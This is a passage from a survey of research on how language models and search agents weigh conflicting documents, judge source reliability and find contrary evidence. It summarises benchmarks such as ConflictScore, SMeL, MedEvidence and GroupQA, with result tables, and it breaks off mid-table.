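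Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents drawn from earlier datasets, to check the labelling step. Some conflicts are real disagreements on the web, while others are artificial, such as a passage naming Joe Biden as the author of *Dreams from My Father*. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the cases without one. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark's labels.

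### Asking for balance

Liu and colleagues then used the score to compare three models on 100 ConflictBench topics where web pages disagree. Each model received the pages and wrote a three-paragraph report. A plain prompt did not mention disagreement. A "Balanced" prompt instructed the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts, and a "Super-Balanced" prompt added detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the sources agree.

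| Model | Plain (CS-C / CS-R) | Balanced | Super-Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 / 0.146 | 0.504 / 0.142 | 0.502 / 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 / 0.152 | 0.510 / 0.145 | 0.512 / 0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 / 0.171 | 0.520 / 0.164 | 0.558 / 0.185 |

About half of all claims had documents on both sides, whatever the prompt. The prompts for balance barely changed the scores, and the most detailed one made Qwen3-32B worse. With only 100 reports per setting, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

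This seems to contradict Cattan and colleagues, who more than doubled a model's score on disputed questions by changing the prompt. The difference may come from what each test counts. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed rules about attribution lead a model to write separate sentences for each side, and ConflictScore can penalise each of them. Suppose the falls answer says "Four trials found fewer falls. One trial found no effect." If the labelling model labels the first sentence as contradicted by the contrary trial and the second as contradicted by the four favourable trials, CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 0.5, the average of 0.2 and 0.8. The answer is honest and complete, and a judge reading all of it would probably approve, but it scores worse than the flat claim that the programme works. So the ConflictScore results are weak evidence that prompting doesn't help, and a low score is easier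 to interpret than a high one.

The labels may be more useful as feedback. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then told them where their sources conflicted and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked it to take account of the evidence. But the second attempt sometimes made answers worse. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so a single fringe page is enough to mark a claim as contested, which can create false balance.

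### When hedging counts as a failure

Other researchers penalise answers that only hedge. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 3,602 medical and biological questions, each with about four abstracts from the research database PubMed. Where studies disagree and nothing in the abstracts explains why, the model has to choose the better-supported conclusion and report the opposing findings as limitations. Reviewers chose the reference conclusion using criteria such as preferring randomised trials to preliminary work, and kept only questions where they thought one side clearly had better support.

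The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The stronger models usually passed 85% to 95% of the time when the studies agreed, when the studies' different conditions explained their different results, or when the studies didn't answer the question. When the studies really conflicted, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time, even when told what kind of conflict it was and how to handle it. In an automated analysis of 5,376 failed answers, 69% failed because the model didn't commit to a main conclusion.

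Part of this may be reasonable caution. One question is about how ANP, a heart hormone, affects renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, and others found that it inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition, but a careful reader with four abstracts might well call the question open. Zhang and colleagues also found that the stronger models' failures shifted towards conclusions that the abstracts supported but the reviewers didn't prefer. A low score therefore reflects both excessive hedging and disagreements that experts might have among themselves.

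A system's score on conflicting evidence depends partly on which answer the test's designers wanted, so the same sentence can do well on one test and badly on another. For the five opened trials, "the evidence is mixed" would probably do well on ConflictScore but fail here because it doesn't state a conclusion. "The programme works" states one but fails here because it leaves out the contrary trial, and it loses marks on ConflictScore too. "The programme probably works, though one of the five trials found no effect" should do well on both, as long as ConflictScore's first step keeps it as one claim. It also seems the most useful answer for someone deciding whether to join the programme, though Cattan and colleagues' judge might still mark it down for leaning to one side.

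### Repetition and order

None of these scores shows why a model sided with some documents and not others. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) investigated this by changing the documents and comparing the model's answers. It introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with 15,058 web documents, about nine per question and split almost evenly between yes and no. The model saw one paragraph from each document, without its web address or date.

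In the main experiment, a model first answered without any documents and then received up to ten that opposed its answer. These were either distinct documents or another model's paraphrases of a single document. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models tested. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 70% of cases with paraphrases and 63% with distinct documents, and DeepSeek-R1-8B did so in 77% and 68%. With only one or two documents, distinct ones changed Llama's answer more often, but the paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew.

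This would be a serious error in the falls example, where counting one favourable trial twice was enough to cancel out the contrary one. But repetition may not explain the whole effect. An automated rating classed three-quarters of the GroupQA documents as weak evidence, and one sample "document" against the diamond industry is just the reference for a journal article. Ten distinct web paragraphs may include several like that, whereas ten paraphrases written by a model are at least clean and readable. It would be fairer to have the model rewrite the distinct documents too.

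The effect of repetition was also smaller when the model started with one document on each side, which is closer to the falls example. Distinct documents then influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases sometimes still had more influence on some smaller models. Document order had a modest effect, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

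When Naphade asked the models directly whether the documents conflicted, they reported a contradiction about 90% of the time. They were much worse at identifying which document had most affected their answer. Naphade removed documents one at a time to see which removal changed Llama's answer most, and separately asked Llama to name that document. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

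*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each document influences longer answers. The dataset, published in September 2026, has 5,781 items. The model must find the one correct answer in about half of them and summarise several valid accounts in the rest. For the summaries, the researchers use a small language model to estimate how much each document raises the probability of the words in the answer. They convert these estimates into a score from 0, if all the documents contribute equally, to 100, if only one contributes. An answer that drew equally on three of five documents and ignored the other two would score 50.

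On documents with opposing viewpoints, GPT-5 scored 30 for balance, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34. The imbalance often favoured the first document. When documents described different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the influence on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, a much larger effect than in GroupQA. Answers could also be unbalanced even when their claims were supported. On opposing viewpoints, GPT-OSS-20B scored 34.5 for balance, although the documents supported 92.5% of its claims. Equal influence isn't always the right goal, because some documents deserve more weight. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (August 2026) found that models followed the more recent source more consistently than the one described as more reliable.

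Evaluators can easily check for order effects by shuffling the documents and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the model's judgement depended partly on the order of the documents, which has no bearing on the truth.

### Why a right answer doesn't show that the model weighed the evidence

Many tests avoid the question of balance by using questions with a known answer and counting how often the model gets it right. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (May 2026), Chen, Qian and colleagues explained that this count doesn't show how the model used the document. Suppose someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model receives a document repeating the myth that it does. If the model says no, it may have examined the document and rejected it, or ignored it and answered from memory. If it says yes, it may have followed the document even though it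 would have answered correctly from memory, or its memory may already have contained the myth.

Testing more cases helps, but only if they differ in the right way. The table shows what three idealised models would answer, assuming that the one that weighs evidence does it well:

| Model | Memory right, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Memory wrong, document right |
|---|---|---|---|
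| Weighs the document | Right | Right | Right |
| Follows any document | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Ignores documents | Right | Right | Wrong |

A test that uses only false documents on familiar subjects can't distinguish the first model from the third, and one that uses only accurate documents can't distinguish the first from the second. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) provides GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question the same but varies whether the supplied facts are right, wrong, mixed or missing, so any change in the score comes from those facts. In October 2026 the paper reported that existing methods for handling such conflicts did well either when the supplied facts were right or when they were wrong, but not both.

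Chen, Qian and colleagues found the same trade-off with their own prompt. It tells the model to state the answer the document implies, the answer it would give from memory, whether the two differ and which premise causes the difference, before giving a final answer. On 2,250 questions with altered documents, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63% to 78%. On the same questions with the original documents, accuracy fell from 85% to 67%. The prompt made the model less likely to rely on documents in general, which helped only when the documents were wrong.

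They then tested whether the written steps affected the answer by inserting a sentence saying that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the document completely. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 78.1% to 28.0%, a loss of 64% of its correct answers. The prompt had also made three Claude models more accurate, by two to five percentage points, but the inserted sentence changed their accuracy by only a few per cent. So a prompt can improve accuracy in two families of models without working the same way in both. The test is imprecise because the inserted sentence contains an instruction as well as a false statement, and Gemini may simply have obeyed the instruction.

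In this work, Gemini 2.5 Flash with an ordinary RAG prompt answered only 15% of 500 TruthfulQA questions correctly when each question came with a single document stating the most common misconception. The test was a deliberate worst case, and the researchers didn't run the same questions without a document, so it isn't clear how many of the wrong answers the document caused.

### What a fixed set of documents leaves out

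These experiments can't show how a system searches. An agent might perfectly summarise any conflicting documents it is given and still write one-sided reports because its queries only bring up favourable trials.

Using ConflictScore to train a search agent could teach it to open fewer contrary trials. In the falls example, a flat claim gets a CS-R of 0.2 if the agent opened the contrary trial and 0, the better score, if it didn't. Scoring the answer against the whole candidate pool removes that incentive, because the flat claim gets 0.4 whatever the agent opened. But then someone has to assemble the pool, and the score no longer shows whether the agent ignored the contrary trials or never found them.

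The mix of documents is often artificial too. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the search results for only five of their 458 questions, even though they had chosen questions likely to produce conflicts. Tests that plant a false passage in every case therefore measure how a model handles something that may be rare in ordinary searches. They help show how easily someone could manipulate the model, but they are a poor guide to how often its everyday answers are wrong.

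The answers in these experiments also have no real consequences. A model writes about hot dogs or infinite scrolling, a judge grades the text, and nobody acts on it. Even the PubMed questions don't involve an actual patient. In a deployed product, the company's instructions may push the model towards short, confident answers, and a user may make clear which answer they want. Either could make the model more or less willing to mention a contrary trial, and a test with fixed documents and a neutral prompt can't show which. A hospital that wants to know how its own search agent treats contrary trials would have to test the agent with its actual instructions and the kinds of requests the hospital's doctors make.

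## Tests of whether models discount the right sources

A model can mention both sides of a disagreement and still base its answer on the less reliable one. The twenty falls trials were equally good, and ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, but real search results mix careful research with jokes, rumours and sales pages. To test whether a model can tell good sources from bad, researchers give it sources of known quality and check which ones affect its answer.

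### Two opposite errors

A model can believe a source that deserves little trust, or dismiss one that deserves a lot. A test needs both sound and flawed sources to catch both errors, just as it needs both right and wrong documents to show whether a model weighs them. Suppose ten of the falls trials are now sound and ten have a serious flaw, such as losing most of their participants. One simple score for how well a model tells them apart is

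$$D = a_{\text{sound}} - a_{\text{flawed}}$$

where $a_{\text{sound}}$ is the share of sound sources that the model accepts and $a_{\text{flawed}}$ is the share of flawed ones. A model that believes everything scores 0, as does one that distrusts everything, and a perfect model scores 1. But the evaluator should still report the two shares separately. A model that accepts nine sound trials and six flawed ones scores 0.3, and so does a model that accepts four sound trials and one flawed one. The first is too trusting and the second too suspicious.

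*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (January 2026) found the second pattern in judgements about cause and effect. On its easiest questions, which involve telling correlation from causation, frontier models rejected nearly all the invalid claims, but some also rejected valid ones. Their overall accuracy could still look good because rejecting a causal claim is often the safe choice.

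### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, August 2025) checked whether models use the clues that people use to judge sources online, such as which website a page comes from. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could already know the facts. Each document had a label giving its supposed source, and the prompt told the model to discard untrustworthy sources.

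The test has three tasks. The model answers a question when only a bad source contains the answer, answers one when a good and a bad source disagree, and writes a summary from a good and a bad source. These are the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if any, was Britannica:

| Task | Correct behaviour | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bad source has an answer | Say "I don't know" | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
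| The two sources disagree | Give Britannica's answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Summary from both | Leave out the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

GPT-4o and o3 almost always repeated a number from a story when they had no better source. But o3 nearly always chose Britannica when it had both, so it could tell which source was more reliable. The first task tests only whether a model relies on a source it should discount, so a model that always said "I don't know" would get a perfect score. That model would fail the second task, which counts not answering as a mistake.

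Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with unreliable articles about the same events and inserted a trivial contradiction, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini failed to give the Reuters version for 24% of the 150 pairs it was tested on. It answered "I don't know" for 22% of the pairs, so nearly all its failures came from not relying on a good source. When the researchers asked about this, Gemini typically answered that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, even though it hadn't used that article. The published error rate counts these cases as hallucinations, along with the few in which Gemini probably relied on the worse article.

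The summaries show a similar gap between what a model recognises and what it does. In one case Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models which reason before answering do better overall, but in the summaries o3 used fan fiction, 4chan and unsigned documents more often than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. Every model in the table used facts from Reddit in more than half of its summaries. This may not always have been wrong, because the researchers class forums as potentially trustworthy and nothing else in the input contradicted those facts.

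These models are now old, but newer evidence is similar. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (June 2026) reported that six models reliably spotted flawed methods when they saw a single claim and were told to review its statistics, but questioned the same claim far less often when it was one of four sources. Adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. The models may also be less skilled at reviewing single claims than the first result suggests, since they criticised every claim they saw under the review prompt.

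### Preferences between kinds of source

In the SMeL documents, the source and the writing style changed together, so a model might have preferred Britannica's prose to its name. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the two. In January 2026 they published results for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. Both tables in a pair describe the same invented person, building or organisation but differ in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model has to choose between the two versions, first without any sources and then with an invented source for each. The preference for the source behind version A is

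$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Suppose a model, without sources, gives one of two possible birth dates a probability of 55%. If the probability rises to 75% when a civil registry supports that date and a social media user supports the other, the model's preference for the registry is 20 percentage points.

The design rules out several other explanations. Schuster and colleagues showed the model every pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first table would cancel out. Tables have no prose style to influence the model, and because the people and sources are invented, it can't rely on what it remembers about them. Subtracting the answer the model gives without sources removes any tendency to find one of the two details more plausible.

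The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The models had no way to know which source's version was right, but when they could also choose "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 gave that option a probability below 13% on average.

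A model's stated views about sources only roughly predict how it uses them. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated a preference in the same direction as their choices had shown, but stronger. In 38, they stated the opposite preference.

Repetition could also reverse the ranking, as it often did in GroupQA. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, the models preferred it to the government's. But when a single table was attributed to two users, the models mostly still preferred the government's. So they responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind a claim. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced this effect by nearly 80% in one small model.

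It is harder to judge whether the ranking is good. A civil registry should be reliable on when someone was born, but a government may be a poor source on its own failures. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is right in every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although he was an individual and *Pravda* an institution. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark from October, similarly warns that a model's sensitivity to clues about sources doesn't measure whether its answers are correct.

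Two other projects address parts of this problem. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (July 2026) uses graded reliability scores for real websites to test whether a model changes its beliefs because a source is reliable and a claim accurate, or for worse reasons such as the source's popularity. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026) gives invented informants a track record and varies the subject of their claims, because someone can be reliable on one subject and not on another.

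Labels that say whether a human or a language model wrote a document can affect a model's citations even when they have little effect on its answer. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. That document was labeled as written by a human and the other nine as written by a language model, or the reverse. Swapping only the labels changed citation quality by 5 to 18 percentage points, and the models cited the right document more often when it had the human label.

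In one comparison, GPT-4 cited the right document for 65% of questions when the document's label named a language model and 72% when it named a human. It answered 74% of questions correctly in both cases. This suggests that the label affected GPT-4's citations more than its use of the documents' content. The machine-written versions only reworded the originals, so there was no basis for distrusting them here, though distrust of machine-written text can be reasonable in other settings.

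### Comparing models with medical reviewers

Medicine offers a firmer standard because experts have already judged much of the evidence. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, assesses their quality and often combines their results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions drawn from the conclusions of 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that specialises in them. For each question, a model receives the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and must say whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. It can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that there isn't enough data.

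In results from May 2025, DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, the highest rate of the 24 models, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did best when a treatment clearly raised or lowered the outcome and worst when the reviewers called the effect uncertain. They rarely gave that answer and often chose a more definite one. Extra medical training didn't help, and neither did a prompt telling the model to summarise each study's design and participants and grade its evidence.

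Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. A main piece of their evidence is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether a study agreed, by giving it that study alone and checking whether it reached the review's answer. For a question with only one study, this comes close to sorting the questions by whether DeepSeek V3 got them right. Models in general did better when more of the studies agreed with the review, so the pattern is probably not just a product of the method.

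A review can also differ from all its studies for reasons unrelated to their quality. Several trials may each be too small to show an effect that becomes clear when reviewers combine them. A model that misses this effect has failed to combine the results, which is different from failing to be sceptical. The models also received the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and just the abstract of the rest, and an abstract may not mention the flaw that worried the reviewers. The models rarely called an effect uncertain, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

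In Zhang and colleagues' test from November 2026, newer models seem to make the opposite mistake, as most failures came from not committing to a conclusion. But the correct answer was always a conclusion when studies conflicted, so the test couldn't detect overconfidence. It is therefore unclear whether models have become more cautious since MedEvidence or whether the newer test just penalises caution. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), also from November, uses a rubric to score how agents synthesise clinical evidence. A rubric could settle this if it scored overconfidence and excessive caution separately.

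### Health pages that are wrong

MedEvidence uses real studies, but people who search for health advice also find pages that are simply wrong. In September 2025, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested both kinds of page. They used 27 questions about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and 22 about treatments for COVID-19. Human assessors had already marked web documents for each question as helpful or harmful, depending partly on whether they agreed with the medical consensus. The researchers gave a model one document at a time and checked whether its answer was right. GPT-5's accuracy on neutrally worded questions was:

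| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Harmful | 43.4% | 80.2% |

On general health questions, a single harmful page cut GPT-5's accuracy by almost half, although the model usually answered correctly without any page. GPT-5 also made very good use of the helpful pages, so telling it to distrust all documents would probably make it miss some questions it now answers correctly. With a harmful page, accuracy on general health fell to 36.5% when the user's question also assumed the wrong answer, for instance by saying that a doctor had recommended a treatment that doesn't work.

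Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more carefully on COVID-19 because it attracted so much misinformation. That may be right, but the documents also differed. The COVID-19 pages were news articles, while the others came from the general web, so the harmful COVID-19 pages may have been less persuasive. The baselines are also imprecise because there were so few questions. For GPT-5 on general health, the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 96%.

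The researchers also used pages that a language model had written from scratch to support the wrong answer. Given one of these pages, GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 1.7% of general health questions whose wording favoured the right answer. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39% or 45%, depending on which page came first. An agent that finds a bad page is therefore much less likely to be misled if it keeps searching and finds a good one, though the good page didn't fully offset the bad one.

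### Treatments that can't be real

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models would notice evidence that nobody should believe. The researchers took 203 MedEvidence questions and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, an unsuitable medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They left the rest of the text unchanged, so a trial might report that a bowling ball or mustard gas had helped patients.

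The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as though the treatment were real. Without the trials they were more likely to say that the effect was uncertain, so they had some ability to detect that the question was odd. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, every model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the replaced treatments than for the real ones, averaged over the four kinds. The comparison with real treatments matters because a prompt can make a model doubt everything equally without helping it recognise bad evidence.

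The models' written reasoning sometimes shows how they explained away the oddity. One model interpreted "SIM card" as possibly meaning a flat, absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses gave no sign that anything was wrong. Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-7B internally represented the word "toaster". After about six mentions in the altered trials, the representation resembled that of a medical treatment. This didn't happen when the word appeared in random sentences from other trials. When a second model flagged the dangerous or implausible evidence, the two small models tested became only slightly more cautious.

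Not all of these answers are mistakes. A made-up word could be the name of a new drug, and the questions asked what followed "given these studies", which a model could reasonably treat as a reading exercise. For the objects and poisons, a careful doctor would also report what the trials said, but would add that something had gone badly wrong with them. When the models answered in their own words, they could have added such a warning, but rarely did.

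### Old evidence

Medical advice also goes out of date, and an old abstract may look as authoritative as a new one. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues set out to study this in *Contradictions in Context* (November 2025), using PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and questions about 1,476 Australian medicines. They gave five open models, all small by current standards, either the abstracts that best matched the question, those that contradicted each other most, or those that contradicted each other least. They compared the answers with official patient leaflets.

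Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the average score by 18.2%, but their figures for the five models work out to a drop of about 12% to 13%. Even this smaller drop probably overstates the effect of contradiction, because the score also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts. Most of the loss may have come from abstracts that matched the question less well. The score also counts words shared with the leaflet, so a correct answer in different words can score low.

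The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of age either, because two recent abstracts can contradict each other. Contradictory abstracts were more common among those published after 2000 than among earlier ones. A better test would give a model the same abstract with different dates. It would cover subjects where medical advice has changed and subjects where it hasn't, since dismissing a sound trial only because it is old is also an error.

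### Faithful to the documents, or right

Developers often want a model to be faithful to its documents, meaning that it bases its answer on them and not on memory. Faithfulness is easy to check and reduces made-up claims, but a faithful answer can still be wrong. If an evaluator scored GPT-5's answers to the general health questions for faithfulness, GPT-5 would lose marks whenever it received a harmful page and still gave the correct answer, while a model that repeated every harmful page would get a perfect score. Mo and colleagues measure how often a model reaches the conclusion that the altered trials support, and they warn that a higher rate isn't necessarily better.

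A score for safety or agreement with medical consensus has the opposite problem, because it can reward a model for rejecting evidence that is surprising but true. The first modern chemotherapy drugs were nitrogen mustards, close chemical relatives of mustard gas, and a model that rejected implausible claims would have dismissed the early evidence for them. Search is most useful when the documents contain information the model lacks, such as a newly discovered side effect. But surprising true results can be hard for a model to distinguish from surprising false ones. How much it should rely on a document depends on how good the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do, so no fixed level of reliance is right for every question.

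Evaluators can at least avoid combining everything into one score. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (November 2026) sets out grading criteria that separate whether an answer treats its evidence consistently from whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Under these criteria, a model may exclude a study for a good reason, such as a different patient population, but rejecting the evidence for a claim doesn't prove the opposite. A model that rejected a flawed trial supporting the falls programme and then said the programme doesn't work would pass on the exclusion but fail on the conclusion.

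The answer format can also limit which answers a test credits. A model given trials in which mustard gas cured patients could answer that the trials report a benefit, that this result is almost certainly wrong and that nobody should act on it. That answer is faithful to the trials and safe, but a multiple-choice test that offers only "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain" can't give it full credit.

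## Experiments on whether search agents find and open contrary sources

In the tests so far, researchers gave the model its documents. To test whether a search agent finds contrary sources on its own, an evaluator needs to know which ones it could have found, and nobody knows that for the open web.

In November 2026, Xiao and Yu avoided the problem by inventing the sources. They generated 1,000 small worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about people and events that don't exist. In one of them, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Some documents name Ines Ashdown, which is the right answer, and others name Maren Morrow. No model can have learned the answer in training. A program wrote the documents from templates, so the researchers know which answer each document supports.

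The agent has two tools. One searches by keyword and returns up to three documents, each with a title and a snippet of about nine words. The other opens a document in full. Using either tool draws on a fixed budget. A log records which documents appeared in the search results and which ones the agent opened, and another language model grades the final answer as correct, incorrect or no choice.

Each comparison runs the same agent in the same worlds under two conditions that differ in one respect. If $Z_w$ is 1 when a certain outcome occurs in world $w$ and 0 when it doesn't, the effect over $n$ worlds is

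$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left[Z_w(\text{changed}) - Z_w(\text{unchanged})\right]$$

Both sides of each comparison have the same question, documents and budget, and most comparisons cover about 200 worlds, so a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The ten models were five Claude models, two versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5.

### When the wrong source comes first

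To test the effect of result order, the researchers fixed the first page of results to contain one document for each name and one irrelevant document, and changed only the order of the two names. Listing the wrong name first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 (MiniMax). The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a firm result. When the models received all the relevant documents in full instead of searching, order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten, Qwen3-Next, with a difference of 7.5 points.

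The logs help explain why order mattered more during a search. The agent had only three calls, so after one search it could open two documents. When the wrong name came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document with the right name in only 58 of 200 worlds. It never gave the wrong name in those 58, but it did in roughly 40% of the others, so order probably affected Opus 5 mainly by changing which documents it opened. MiniMax opened the document with the right name in 181 worlds but still gave the wrong name in 66% of them, often after reading both sides.

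The test is slightly unfair to the agents. Each world in the main comparison had three documents supporting the right name and two supporting the wrong one, but an agent with three calls would usually see one of each and have no good reason to prefer either name. The best answer might then be that the sources disagree. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its runs, which partly explains why order affected it so little, while Opus 5 declined in only 3%. The models that received every document in full didn't need to search, and they also had more evidence because they could count three documents against two.

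*Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2026) also suggests that document order matters mainly when it determines what an agent reads. Changing which documents an agent saw steered its decisions, but changing only their order did not.

Agents don't always open a page that ranks high in the search results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed the page with the answer at the top of the first results, and two agents often didn't open it. The researchers also showed 20 results per search instead of five, which increased retrieval of documents containing the answer by 8.6 percentage points but raised accuracy by only about half a point, well within the margin of error.

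### When the user guesses wrong

People often tell an assistant what they already think. To test how this affects a search, Xiao and Yu used worlds with three documents supporting each of two possible authors of a book. The right author is supported by firsthand records from the time and the wrong one by later records, so a careful reader has grounds to choose. The user either just asks the question or also suggests the wrong author, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check.

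The user's wrong guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and the researchers excluded Fable 5 because of missing responses. The table shows where the six affected models went wrong. Contrary documents here are those that contradict the user's guess and contain the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Contrary document surfaced, without and with the guess | Contrary document opened, without and with the guess | Gave the user's answer after opening one |
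|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76%, 21% | 76%, 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76%, 35% | 76%, 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76%, 66% | 58%, 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76%, 75% | 75%, 68% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76%, 75% | 76%, 74% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75%, 75% | 75%, 74% | 18% |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the contrary documents, but when they opened one, they seldom gave the user's answer. Qwen3-Next usually found a contrary document but often didn't open it. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found and opened contrary documents almost as often as when the user had made no guess, and more of their errors came after reading. These categories are approximate. MiniMax, for example, also opened somewhat fewer contrary documents, and even when the user had made no guess, it gave the wrong answer after opening one in 23% of cases.

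A lot of Luna's loss came from its queries. It put the suggested author's name in 79% of them, compared with 14% when the user made no guess. Because the search tool matches keywords, those queries returned documents containing that name. A search engine that matches meaning might have returned a more balanced page of results, as Google did when researchers gave it affirmative and negative versions of the same question. The size of the loss depends partly on the search tool, so 42 points is not a good estimate for a product that searches the web.

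It is also unclear whether this is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The agent may instead have treated the user as a source who might know something, or it may tend to agree with users. Following the user's lead can help, since Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points when the user's guess was right. When the agents had to state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed much less, and the only detectable change was an improvement for GLM-5. But a model is unlikely to guess either of the two names as the author of an invented book, so its guess may have little influence on the search.

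Pagadala and colleagues first collected wrong answers that the model gave without any sources. They then put one of these answers back into the conversation and supplied passages containing the right answer. The accuracy of one model, Nemotron, dropped by 16.1 points when the wrong answer appeared as its own confident earlier reply. Deference to the user can't explain that drop, since the user hadn't suggested anything. When the user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy dropped by 32.9 points. The extra loss may come from deference to the user or from the more forceful wording, because both changed at once. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, more often because it declined to answer than because it repeated the user's claim.

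A better test would have the user, the model and an unnamed third party suggest the same wrong answer in the same words. If only the user's suggestion lowered accuracy, confirmation bias would be an unlikely explanation.

### Asking agents to look for the other side

One possible remedy is to tell agents to look for contrary evidence. Xiao and Yu tested two such instructions on six models, and the user offered a wrong guess in every run. The first instruction was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to accuracy and to the share of runs in which the agent opened a contrary document.

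| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
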